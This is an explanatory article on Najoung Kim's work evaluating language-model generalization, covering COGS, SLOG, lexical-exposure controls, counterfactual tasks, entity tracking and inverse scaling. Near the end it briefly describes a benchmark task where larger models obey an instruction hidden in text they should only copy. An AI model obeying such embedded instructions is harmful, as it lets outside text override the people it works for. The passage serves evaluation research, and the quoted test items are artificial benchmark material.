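# Najoung Kim on evaluating language model generalization and capability claims

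## Najoung Kim and the COGS test of 2020

Najoung Kim is a linguist and computational cognitive scientist at Boston University. She studies how people and language models work out the meaning of sentences they have not seen before. She earned her PhD in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University and held a faculty fellowship at New York University's Center for Data Science before moving to Boston. She has also worked at Google as a visiting faculty researcher, according to her Boston University staff profile, though the newer biography for her 2026 Stanford talk, *Language Models for Language Sciences*, does not mention the post. Much of her research concerns how to evaluate whether a model that answers correctly has generalized or has reused something from its training.

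This is hard to tell with modern models. Developers first pretrain them on a large amount of general text, and may then fine-tune them on examples of a particular task. A pretrained model may have already seen almost any test sentence, or something close to it. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) avoided this problem by using no pretraining. Kim, then at Johns Hopkins, and Tal Linzen of New York University wrote a small grammar of English, generated sentences from it and trained small models on only those sentences, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

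COGS (the COmpositional Generalization Challenge based on Semantic Interpretation) tests compositional generalization, the ability to understand or produce a new expression by combining known parts in a known way. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" on first hearing. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this ability central to a 1988 argument against neural networks as models of the mind, and researchers have since disputed whether such networks can acquire it. In later talks, Kim defines compositionality more finely.

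### How the test works

The task is semantic parsing: the model reads an English sentence and writes out its logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the formula is

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each *x* stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. The asterisk marks a noun with "the". The agent performs the action and the theme is what it acts on, so the formula describes an eating event, x2, in which a hedgehog eats the cake.

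The training set shows "hedgehog" in a sentence exactly once, as a subject. It contains plenty of other nouns as objects. The test then presents "The baby liked the hedgehog", for which the same conventions give

`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

The training data contains the word, the verb, and the way English marks an object, but not the combination of the three. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children can use a noun in a new role before age two.

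They built 21 such gaps, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

| Gap between training and test | Number and kind | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in a new role: common or proper noun from subject to object, or from object to subject (4); common or proper noun from isolated word to subject or object (4); verb from isolated word to infinitive (1) | 9 lexical | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. |
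| Verb in a new pattern: active to passive and back (2); "Emily baked" to a use with an object (1); "The glass shattered" to a use with an object (1); "ship the cake to John" to "ship John the cake" and back (2) | 6 lexical | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Noun with a verb that gives its subject another part: agent to theme (1); theme to agent, with two classes of verb (2) | 3 lexical | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
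| Prepositional phrase on the subject instead of the object | 1 structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Deeper nesting of "that" clauses (1) or of prepositional phrases (1) | 2 structural | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | The same sentence with "on the floor" added at the end. |

Lexical generalization means using a known word in a familiar sentence structure in which it never appeared during training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. Structural generalization means interpreting a sentence structure that never appeared during training, for which there is no ready template.

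### The results of 2020

Kim and Linzen trained three networks: a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and two versions of the older LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word. On new sentences of the kinds seen in training, the Transformer got 96% right and both LSTMs got 99%. On the withheld combinations, the Transformer fell to 35%, the ordinary LSTM to 32%, and the LSTM that processes sentences in both directions to 16%. These models are six years old and small, with about ten million parameters each, so the figures don't indicate how well a 2026 model understands English.

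The experiment is informative because of the drop in accuracy between the two sets of sentences. A network could score 96% either by learning a general rule about objects or by keeping a good record of which nouns occur where. The 35% score, taken alone, might only mean that logical forms are hard to write, but the 96% score shows that the same network can handle the vocabulary and the notation when the combination is familiar. In most of the 21 types, only the combination changes, and most of the accuracy is lost.

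Chance also had a large effect on the results. Kim and Linzen ran each design with five random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The runs barely differed on familiar sentences. On the new combinations the standard deviation was 6 to 8 percentage points, and results on single types varied much more. Networks that looked equally good on the ordinary test had evidently learned different things, which that test alone would not have shown.

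Nearly all the models' successes were on lexical cases. Accuracy on the three structural types was zero or close to it. A Transformer five times as large did no better. Showing each withheld word in 100 training sentences instead of one helped considerably, but this change applies only to lexical cases. Kim and Linzen concluded that a higher score would require a stronger built-in bias toward sentence structure than Transformers and LSTMs have.

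### SLOG and later scores

Since 18 of the 21 types are lexical, a model that gets all of those right and fails every structural type scores 86%. Systems soon approached that score. In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu, Manning and Potts collected published results in which better position coding and longer training had raised a Transformer from 35% to 81%, and T5, a pretrained model from Google, had reached 83%. T5 got 97% of the lexical cases right, but only 9% of the deeper prepositional phrases and none of the deeper clauses or sentences with a modified subject. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that Petty and colleagues tried up to 32 layers and the structural scores stayed near zero.

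Li, Donatelli and colleagues, including Kim and Linzen, therefore built *SLOG* (2023), a test with only structural cases. It has 17, three from COGS and 14 new. They cover nesting at unseen depths, modifiers on subjects and indirect objects, and questions and relative clauses in which a phrase appears far from where the listener interprets it, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?" The best Transformer, a fine-tuned T5, scored 40.6%, with Meta's LLaMA just behind. AM-Parser, a system in which a neural network labels each word and hand-written rules combine the labels, scored 70.8%.

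The breakdown of the modifier cases tells more than the totals. All the figures are percentages correct.

| Test sentence | Transformer without pretraining | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
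| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

In the first three rows the same phrase plays the same role, yet accuracy drops sharply when another noun comes between the verb and a phrase that belongs to it. Given "A cat on the mat froze", the Transformers often identified the mat as what froze. They seem to favor the nearest noun, which works well on the training sentences and requires no grasp of their structure. AM-Parser's built-in rules help only with the kinds of sentence their designer anticipated. It failed every question like "What did Emma say" because the version that Li and colleagues used cannot build trees with crossing branches.

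Zichao Wei of Saarland University has since raised the SLOG record. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaced AM-Parser's rules with ones that record whether a word combines with a partner on its left or its right. The new system scored 75.9% with the same pretrained network as AM-Parser and 90.7% with a stronger one. A few months earlier, Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, had reported 67.3% for a network that learns how to combine words, although a grammar still supplied its training labels. This earlier system scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns, with its errors concentrated in particular structures. Wei sorted the 1,000 sentences by structure and found six patterns with every sentence right and four with every sentence wrong. Wei's explanation of the failures deserves some caution because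 it relies on the training set having no questions or relative clauses, and Li and colleagues list both among their training sentences.

These later scores come from purpose-built parsers, so they don't show how a frontier model of 2026 would do. Even if one were tested, pretraining would make its score hard to interpret.

Researchers also dispute the cause of the structural gap. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute it to the training data rather than the Transformer. COGS contains many different nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, so a model gets ample evidence that nouns are interchangeable but hardly any that noun phrases are. When Moisio and colleagues added more ways of building noun phrases to the training sentences, performance on modified subjects improved. Across their datasets, this kind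 of diversity helped structural and lexical generalization equally. If they are right, the gap Kim and Linzen measured is real but does not justify the call for a stronger built-in bias.

### Does the notation cause the failures?

Wu and colleagues object that COGS is presented as a test of meaning but in fact tests how formulas are written. Any number of formulas can express the same meaning, but COGS counts only one as correct. They changed the notation, or added training material that doesn't change the intended meanings, and looked at how the scores were affected.

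Deleting the redundant "x _" before each number raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose objects were proper names that had appeared only in isolation in training. The test of deeper nesting also turned out to test length, because deeper sentences have longer formulas, with position numbers that never occurred in training. When Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples to make longer ones without any new nesting, accuracy on deeper nesting rose well past the best published Transformer results. Kim and Linzen had seen a sign of the length problem themselves, since the model had ended its output too early in 90% of the errors on nesting.

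The evidence is more mixed for modified subjects. In the COGS training data, prepositional phrases modify only objects, which come late in the sentence and so have high position numbers. Moving some objects to the front of their sentences raised the Transformer's accuracy from 0% to 18.6%. Adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" raised it to 24.7%, or to 82.7% when the formula used the same label as for prepositional phrases. The highest score is the least informative, because training then includes subjects with a modifier after the noun, which is close to the structure held out for testing.

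The objection shows that the zeros overstated the models' incapacity, but a gap remains. Wu and colleagues built their repairs into a revised test, ReCOGS, which accepts any formula equivalent to the correct one. On modified subjects, the Transformer still scored only 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%. SLOG ignores variable names and the order of clauses when scoring, and its training set includes free-standing phrases like "the cat on the table" to break the link between modified nouns and late positions. T5 still scored below 1% on modified subjects. Length doesn't explain all the failures either. On deeply nested clauses of the "the cat that the dog chased" type, every Transformer in SLOG scored zero, even when the answer was no longer than the answers in training.

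Wu and colleagues also question whether the test is fair. A learner who sees prepositional phrases only on objects could reasonably infer that they belong only there, and many languages do treat subjects and objects differently. Moisio and colleagues reply that this objection relies on a standard of fairness, proposed by Geiger and colleagues in 2019, that is too strict because it would disqualify all three structural types in COGS. The objection has some force against COGS but less against SLOG, whose free-standing phrases are evidence that modifiers can occur elsewhere.

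### Does language follow rules at all?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reject the premise of the test. They argue that speakers command a huge network of constructions, learned pairings of form and function that have their own restrictions and are sensitive to frequency and context. Rules overgenerate, since they would allow "Explain him the problem", which speakers avoid. Weissweiler and colleagues single out the COGS step from "Jane gave the cake to John" to "Jane gave John the cake". Which version people choose depends on the verb, the dialect and what the conversation has already established, so a model that fails to apply the pattern in every case may be behaving as people do.

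Kim and Linzen had conceded much of this in 2020. They pointed out that "donate" works with "to the museum" but sounds odd in "donated the museum the book", restricted COGS to verbs that allow both forms, and left the learning of such limits to future work. COGS also tests only whether a model understands a sentence, not whether it would choose that sentence. A speaker may prefer "shipped the cake to John" and still know, on hearing "Jane shipped John the cake", who ended up with the cake.

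The objection is strongest for the six types in which a verb changes its pattern, and perhaps for the deepest nesting, up to twelve levels, which no one follows in conversation. But people understand three to five levels of nested "that" clauses, and the models of 2020 failed there too. The worst failures also include ordinary sentences such as "The cake on the table burned". No theory of constructions predicts that an English speaker will take "A cat on the mat froze" to mean that the mat froze.

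Weissweiler and colleagues' criticism is stronger when applied to high scores. COGS gives "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes" the same formula with the nouns swapped, although "love" means something different in each, so a parser could score 100% without capturing that difference.

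## 2022 to 2024: when a model has already seen the test words

COGS depends on the network having seen "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as a subject. The small networks of 2020 met that condition, but T5, the pretrained model that reached 83%, did not. Google had pretrained it on a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, which almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as the object of a verb such as "like", "chase" or "feed".

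In December 2022 Kim and Linzen, with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, argued that such a score no longer measures what the test was designed to measure. "Hedgehog" is a context-controlled word, which the test's designers deliberately show in only one kind of context. If the model already saw the word in the missing context during pretraining, it may answer correctly from memory. They called this problem uncontrolled lexical exposure.

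Their analogy was the wug test, which Jean Berko published in 1958. A child hears that a made-up creature is a wug, then sees two of them and finishes a sentence about the pair. The child has never heard "wugs", so a correct answer is evidence of a general rule for plurals. If the experimenter used a slug instead, the child might answer correctly just by remembering the word "slugs".

### Replacing the hedgehog

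Kim, Linzen and Smolensky restored the control by replacing the context-controlled words with strings T5 could not have seen. They generated random strings such as "dvalcxw" and pronounceable ones such as "bahufowu", in shorter and longer versions, and searched T5's training text to confirm that none appeared there. They fine-tuned T5-base, one of the smaller versions of T5, on the altered COGS sentences. Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. The strings' length and whether they were pronounceable made little difference.

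Kim, Linzen and Smolensky also tried a more drastic replacement, in which they added a new token to T5's vocabulary for each context-controlled word. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and for each token it stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, which pretraining adjusts to reflect how the token is used. "Bahufowu" isn't in T5's vocabulary, so T5 normally reads it as a series of shorter pieces whose embeddings it has already learned. The new tokens instead had embeddings that pretraining had never adjusted, and accuracy depended heavily on their starting values. Random values gave 32% accuracy, while the average of the existing embeddings plus some noise gave only 6%. Accuracy was also 6% with spare entries in T5's vocabulary that Google never used in training.

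A lower score might only mean that strange words are hard to process in any sentence. To check this, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky built another test set, Test-Lex, which uses the replaced words in the same kind of context as the training sentences. If training includes "The bahufowu ate the cake", Test-Lex might include "The bahufowu ate the donut", while the generalization test might use "The girl saw the bahufowu". Both tests use the unfamiliar word, but only the generalization test puts it in an unfamiliar context. All figures below are percentages correct for T5-base.

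| Form of the context-controlled words | All withheld combinations | Lexical cases only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Made-up strings, four kinds | 64.2 to 69.2 | 74.0 to 79.8 | 69.9 to 78.3 |
| New embeddings, random values | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New embeddings, average values | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| New embeddings, spare entries | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

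With randomly initialized embeddings, T5 got 79% right in familiar contexts and 37% in new ones, a difference that unfamiliar words alone can't explain. With all four kinds of made-up strings, T5 did at least as well in new contexts as in familiar ones. The loss of 14 to 19 points therefore seems to come from T5's trouble with odd strings rather than from having to use them in a new role. Familiar words clearly raise COGS scores, but the evidence that having seen "hedgehog" as an object was what helped comes from the randomly initialized embeddings, with little support from the string experiment.

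### More pretraining, worse results

The new embeddings introduce a separate complication. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky compared copies of T5-small, an even smaller version of T5, that had received different amounts of pretraining. All the copies used randomly initialized embeddings for the context-controlled words.

| Tokens of pretraining text | Withheld combinations correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9 |
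| 1 million | 67.8 |
| 5 million | 60.2 |
| 25 million | 53.8 |
| 50 million | 51.6 |
| 100 million | 78.7 |
| 1 billion | 72.2 |
| 1 trillion (Google's full T5-small) | 27.9 |

The model with no pretraining scored 75% and the fully pretrained one 28%. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky called this inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models, computing power or data grow. But accuracy was uneven in between, falling to 52% at 50 million tokens and then rising to 79% at 100 million, higher than with no pretraining. The rank correlation between the amount of pretraining and accuracy was weak (rho = -0.29, p = .07).

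The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar contexts also depends heavily on the last row. The fully pretrained model scored 48 points lower in new contexts than in familiar ones, while the difference for every other model was under 10 points. That model was also pretrained on general web text instead of Wikipedia. The experiment shows that one heavily pretrained model handles new embeddings badly, but not that performance declines steadily as pretraining grows. It also makes T5-base's scores of 32% and 6% hard to interpret, because they may partly reflect damage that pretraining does to the handling of new tokens. If so, they understate how well the model combines words it knows.

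Still, the size of the swings is informative because every model had learned its training sentences about the context-controlled words perfectly. A system that applied a general rule about nouns should then do equally well whether the noun is "hedgehog", "bahufowu" or a new token, but T5's performance differed among them.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky recommended different controls for different purposes. Made-up strings resemble the nonce words, such as "gorp" and "pilk", that psychologists use with children, whereas new embeddings have no clear human counterpart. Strings are enough to test whether a model will cope with unfamiliar words in ordinary use. An engineer who plans to add tokens to a model should test new embeddings. A scientist asking whether a network works like a symbolic system would need stable results across all the variations. Kim and her coauthors took no position on whether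 human generalization works by manipulating symbols, or whether intelligence requires symbol manipulation.

None of these controls works for structural generalization. To test properly whether a model generalizes to three or more nested prepositional phrases, a researcher would have to remove every sentence containing them from the pretraining text. The lack of a control hardly mattered for T5, which failed nearly all the structural cases even with real words. Three larger versions did no better.

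### Does pretraining spoil the test or complete it?

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) took up the objection that some COGS tasks are unfair to a model that has seen only the training set. In their view, pretraining can legitimately settle what the training set leaves open, much as a speaker's wider experience of English would.

The argument builds on *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019), which held that a test is fair only if training provides enough data to support the generalization. The paper made this precise with a simple learner, in effect a lookup table that memorizes how each step of an interpretation combines with each kind of input. "The hedgehog" has the same kind of logical form as any other noun with "the", so testing it as an object is fair. "The cake on the table" has a more complicated form, and if training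 never shows that form as a subject, the task is unfair because the lookup table has no entry for it.

Moisio and colleagues describe three findings that Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts offered in support. Lexical cases become harder when the test word appears in less typical contexts than other words of its class. Structural cases become easier when training includes some of the test examples. Models pretrained on data that contained the structure, but not the particular COGS sentences, had no trouble with modified subjects.

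Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical ones. They also find the fairness standard unclear, since Geiger and colleagues describe it in one place as sufficient for a fair test and in another as a minimum requirement. They consider it too strict as well, partly because people can understand sentences with unfamiliar structures. In their example, the subject is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate nearly a whole cake and went to sleep in her burrow, and few readers have met a subject with exactly that structure.

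Kim, Linzen and Smolensky had anticipated part of the disagreement, the argument that withholding the combinations during fine-tuning is enough because fine-tuning is a separate task. They answered that this would test whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words shift context. COGS tests whether knowing what "X saw Y" means is enough to understand "Y saw X", and it can't test that in a model that has seen both.

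A researcher could accept both the 2022 argument for giving models less credit when they succeed and the 2025 argument for blaming them less when they fail, but would then draw few conclusions about generalization from any COGS score. T5's failures on modified subjects are a problem for the claim about pretraining, though. T5 must have read many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so seeing a structure in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will use it after fine-tuning.

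### Familiar tasks with altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which Kim coauthored, tests whether models have memorized whole procedures, such as adding numbers or writing Python. (The lead author is Zhaofeng Wu of MIT, not the Wu of ReCOGS.) Replacing words can't test this, so the study changes the rules of 11 tasks instead. The new versions, called counterfactual tasks, need the same reasoning as the originals but rest on a less common assumption.

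| Task | Usual assumption | Altered assumption | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Running or writing programs | Python counts list positions from 0 | An invented language, ThonPy, counts from 1 | Look up an item in a simple list |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where those pieces start |
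| Finding guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the canvas |

Addition shows how the method works. In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a 1 in the left column stands for nine. In the right column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four ones, so you write 4 and carry 1. In the left column, 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 84. Anyone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation. A model that has mostly memorized sums in base 10 will tend to answer 83.

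A wrong answer might also mean that the model ignored or misunderstood the instruction about base 9, so each task has a comprehension check. For addition, the model has to give the number after 8 in base 9, which is 10. If it passes the check but still adds wrongly, the error is in the addition.

Wu and colleagues tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. All did substantially worse under the altered assumptions, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the assumptions probably doesn't explain its lower scores. In the drawing task, 99% of GPT-3.5's programs were valid code when the object was upright, but only 62% when it was upside down.

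Several details point to memorization. The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers it had to add got longer. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The models still beat chance on most tasks under the altered rules, so they were not only reciting. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the altered version. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that ordinary benchmarks keep some value.

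The two versions of a task may also differ in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. People might also do worse under the altered rules, at least when short of time, but Wu and colleagues did not test people. The scores are more than three years old and don't describe the models of 2026. The method is still useful because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the training data.

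### Tracking objects, and the role of code

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, had the same worry about entity tracking, the skill of following how the things in a text change. For example, a reader of a recipe has to know that the eggs are now part of the batter. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues had reported evidence of this skill in T5 and a similar model. Their texts described seven beakers of colored liquid and gave instructions for pouring and draining them. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state recovered the contents of 75% to 76% of the beakers.

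Kim and Schuster found that in 62.7% of those cases the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In many others the beaker ended up empty, which an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" makes clear. Only 12.4% required following a real change. The classifier got 3.1% of these right, compared with 86.8% of the easy ones.

Kim and Schuster designed a new task to block such shortcuts. It describes seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. For example, if Box 1 holds a peach, and the operations add a watch and then move the peach to Box 4, the model has to complete "Box 1 contains" with only the watch. General knowledge gives no clue to where a watch or a peach will be, and no single operation empties a box regardless of what it held. They also reported accuracy separately by how many operations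 had affected the box, because a model can answer correctly by copying the initial description if no operation has affected it.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 did better than a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven changes to a box, it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It lost only a little accuracy when the examples in the prompt used different wording and objects from the test.

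To find out why, Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had pretrained on a lot of code, did better than the three GPT-3 models, which it had pretrained mainly on text. Training on human feedback could not explain the difference, since one of the successful models had received none. Kim and Schuster suggested that code gives models a stronger incentive to keep track of things, because a program works only if the programmer keeps track of its variables' values. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so something else might explain the difference.

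T5's results complicate the explanation. After fine-tuning on the boxes task, T5 was nearly perfect on new examples in the same format. When both the wording and the objects were new, it was right about 50% of the time on boxes whose contents had changed. The same network without pretraining mostly answered that boxes were empty. Pretraining on text had therefore helped T5 learn the task, even though T5 didn't show the ability until it was fine-tuned.

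Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the code explanation by comparing open base models with versions that the models' developers had trained further on code. The code versions did clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. Gains were minor for Llama 2 at 7 billion and Gemma at 8 billion, and neither version of these two models beat the guessing baseline on the harder cases. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. These pairs are much better evidence than the OpenAI comparison, but the code versions had also had more training overall, and Kim and colleagues had no models trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text.

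Newer work suggests that models can track entities without being large or specially trained on code. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which characters move objects around, then asked models and human readers where an object ended up. They found human-level accuracy in a model with 410 million parameters. Across the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Human readers scored 75% when they had to produce the answer and 79% when they chose between options. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty.

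This question is easier than the boxes task, which requires a complete list of contents. For the small models, Drożdż and Heilbron checked whether the right place was more probable than a wrong one. A model may also be able to answer by finding the last place mentioned together with the object. Still, the results held up when made-up words replaced the objects' names, and they weaken the general claim that text-trained models of modest size can't track entities. They don't refute the benefit of code on the boxes task, because Drożdż and Heilbron compared models by size, not by how much code they were trained on.

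Success on the boxes task may not involve keeping a running record either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with Kim as last author, examined the internal state of Code Llama 13B just before the model named the contents of a box. Simple classifiers could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box in question, but they identified which of the seven boxes held each object less than 30% of the time. The model apparently gathers the relevant information once the question specifies a box, instead of updating all the boxes as it processes the text. When an object is removed, the model marks it with a signal that suppresses it for every box, not just the one it left. Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and confirmed them by testing the models' answers.

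## 2022 and 2023: tasks on which larger models did worse

Developers generally expect a language model to improve with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training text and more computing power for training. T5's low COGS score after full pretraining was one apparent exception. Kim also worked on two broader studies of inverse scaling, where models do worse as these quantities increase. One study collected cases, and the other checked whether they persist in larger models.

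*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) traces the pattern to a mismatch between what developers train a model to do and what people use it for. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of human text. Getting better at this usually helps with other tasks, but human text contains clichés, errors and prejudices, and a model that predicts text better may reproduce them more faithfully.

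### The Inverse Scaling Prize

To find more cases, a group that included Kim ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with results from different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes. They did not award any second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize because no entry met the criteria for them. In particular, many entries did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in real use.

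Someone who tries enough questions on GPT-3 will eventually find some on which its larger versions do worse by chance. The organizers therefore also ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't use. A faulty answer key would also produce inverse scaling, because larger models would lose marks for correct answers, so the organizers hired people to answer a sample of each winning task. Their answers matched the official ones 98% to 100% of the time.

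### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 winning tasks by four likely causes.

| Proposed cause | Task | Example | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates faults in human text | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet. Is the conclusion correct? | Yes | No |
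| The model performs an easier task instead (a distractor task) | NeQA | A beagle is not a type of: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect | David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He wins. Was he right to take it? | No | Yes |

Memo Trap gave some of the most consistent results. In most model families, larger models did steadily worse, and GPT-4, then new, did worse than every GPT-3 model.

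Modus Tollens is harder to interpret. Small models scored nearly 100% and large ones nearly 0%, but the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A small model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score without any logical reasoning, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that larger models lost an ability.

In Hindsight Neglect, David's bet loses $46.70 on average, so he was wrong to take it even though he won. The prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model could learn from these to judge a bet by its outcome, which fits all ten examples but gives the wrong answer about David.

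NeQA shows most clearly how a model can do worse than guessing. Its designers took existing multiple-choice questions and inserted "not" after "is", which reversed the correct answer. Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing between two options, apparently because they couldn't handle the format.

Suppose a larger model can answer 80% of the original questions but overlooks every "not". It picks "dog" for the beagle and makes the same mistake on every other question whose original answer it knows. It is right only on the 20% whose original answer it gets wrong, so it scores 20%. If it learns enough to answer 90% of the original questions, its score drops to 10%. A score well below chance is therefore a sign that the model knows the original answers but overlooks the "not". Once a model starts to account for "not", the same knowledge should raise its score above 50%.

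Training models to follow instructions did not reliably fix these problems. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence without correcting its errors. Inverse scaling on this task was stronger in two model families that were further trained using human ratings.

### From inverse to U-shaped

The largest models in the contest were too small to show whether scores would recover. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM on the 11 tasks. PaLM had up to 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. Kim and Jason Wei (not the Zichao Wei who worked on SLOG) contributed equally to the study, with Yi Tay and Quoc Le as coauthors.

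Four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six showed U-shaped scaling, with accuracy falling and then rising again, and accuracy on one improved steadily. The table gives the percentage correct on seven of the tasks, by number of parameters.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
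| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Redefine (π now means 462; give its first digit) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra (ignore the answers to earlier sums) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |

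Wei and colleagues warn that a U-shape does not mean a task is solved. On NeQA, the largest model still scored below chance and slightly below the smallest model. The recovery on Hindsight Neglect is much more convincing. With only four model sizes, the largest model's score alone can determine whether a task is classed as "inverse" or "U-shaped".

To explain the U-shape, they suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the real task. They call this speculative and did not test it. The explanation fits NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, where the smallest model was near chance, but it fits Redefine less well, because the smallest model scored 71.5% there. Redefine seems better explained by the idea that memorized text gains influence as models grow.

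The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, all four inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. But the choice of example mattered. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when the example varied at random from question to question, but 0.2% when the example was fixed.

They then added written-out reasoning to the fixed example, so that the model would reason step by step before answering. This raised the largest model's score on NeQA from 61.7% to 89.0%, and all four model sizes scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. But on a task about rounding to significant figures, reasoning reduced the largest model's score from 72.8% to 32.5%. The method also depends on someone writing a suitable example for each task, which most users won't do.

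### What a smaller model's score can predict

On the prize task Prompt Injection, performance improved with training compute up to a point and then declined, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. The task tests whether a model ignores an instruction inside text it is only supposed to copy or capitalize. They suggest that the smallest models couldn't do the copying, while the largest had become so good at following instructions that they followed the one in the text. The task measures the probability a model gives to the correct continuation, so part of the decline could come from models becoming more confident in wrong answers rather than giving more of them.

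Wei and colleagues conclude that a downward trend may not continue in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues add that an upward trend may not continue either, and that nobody knows how to predict the model size at which a trend will reverse.

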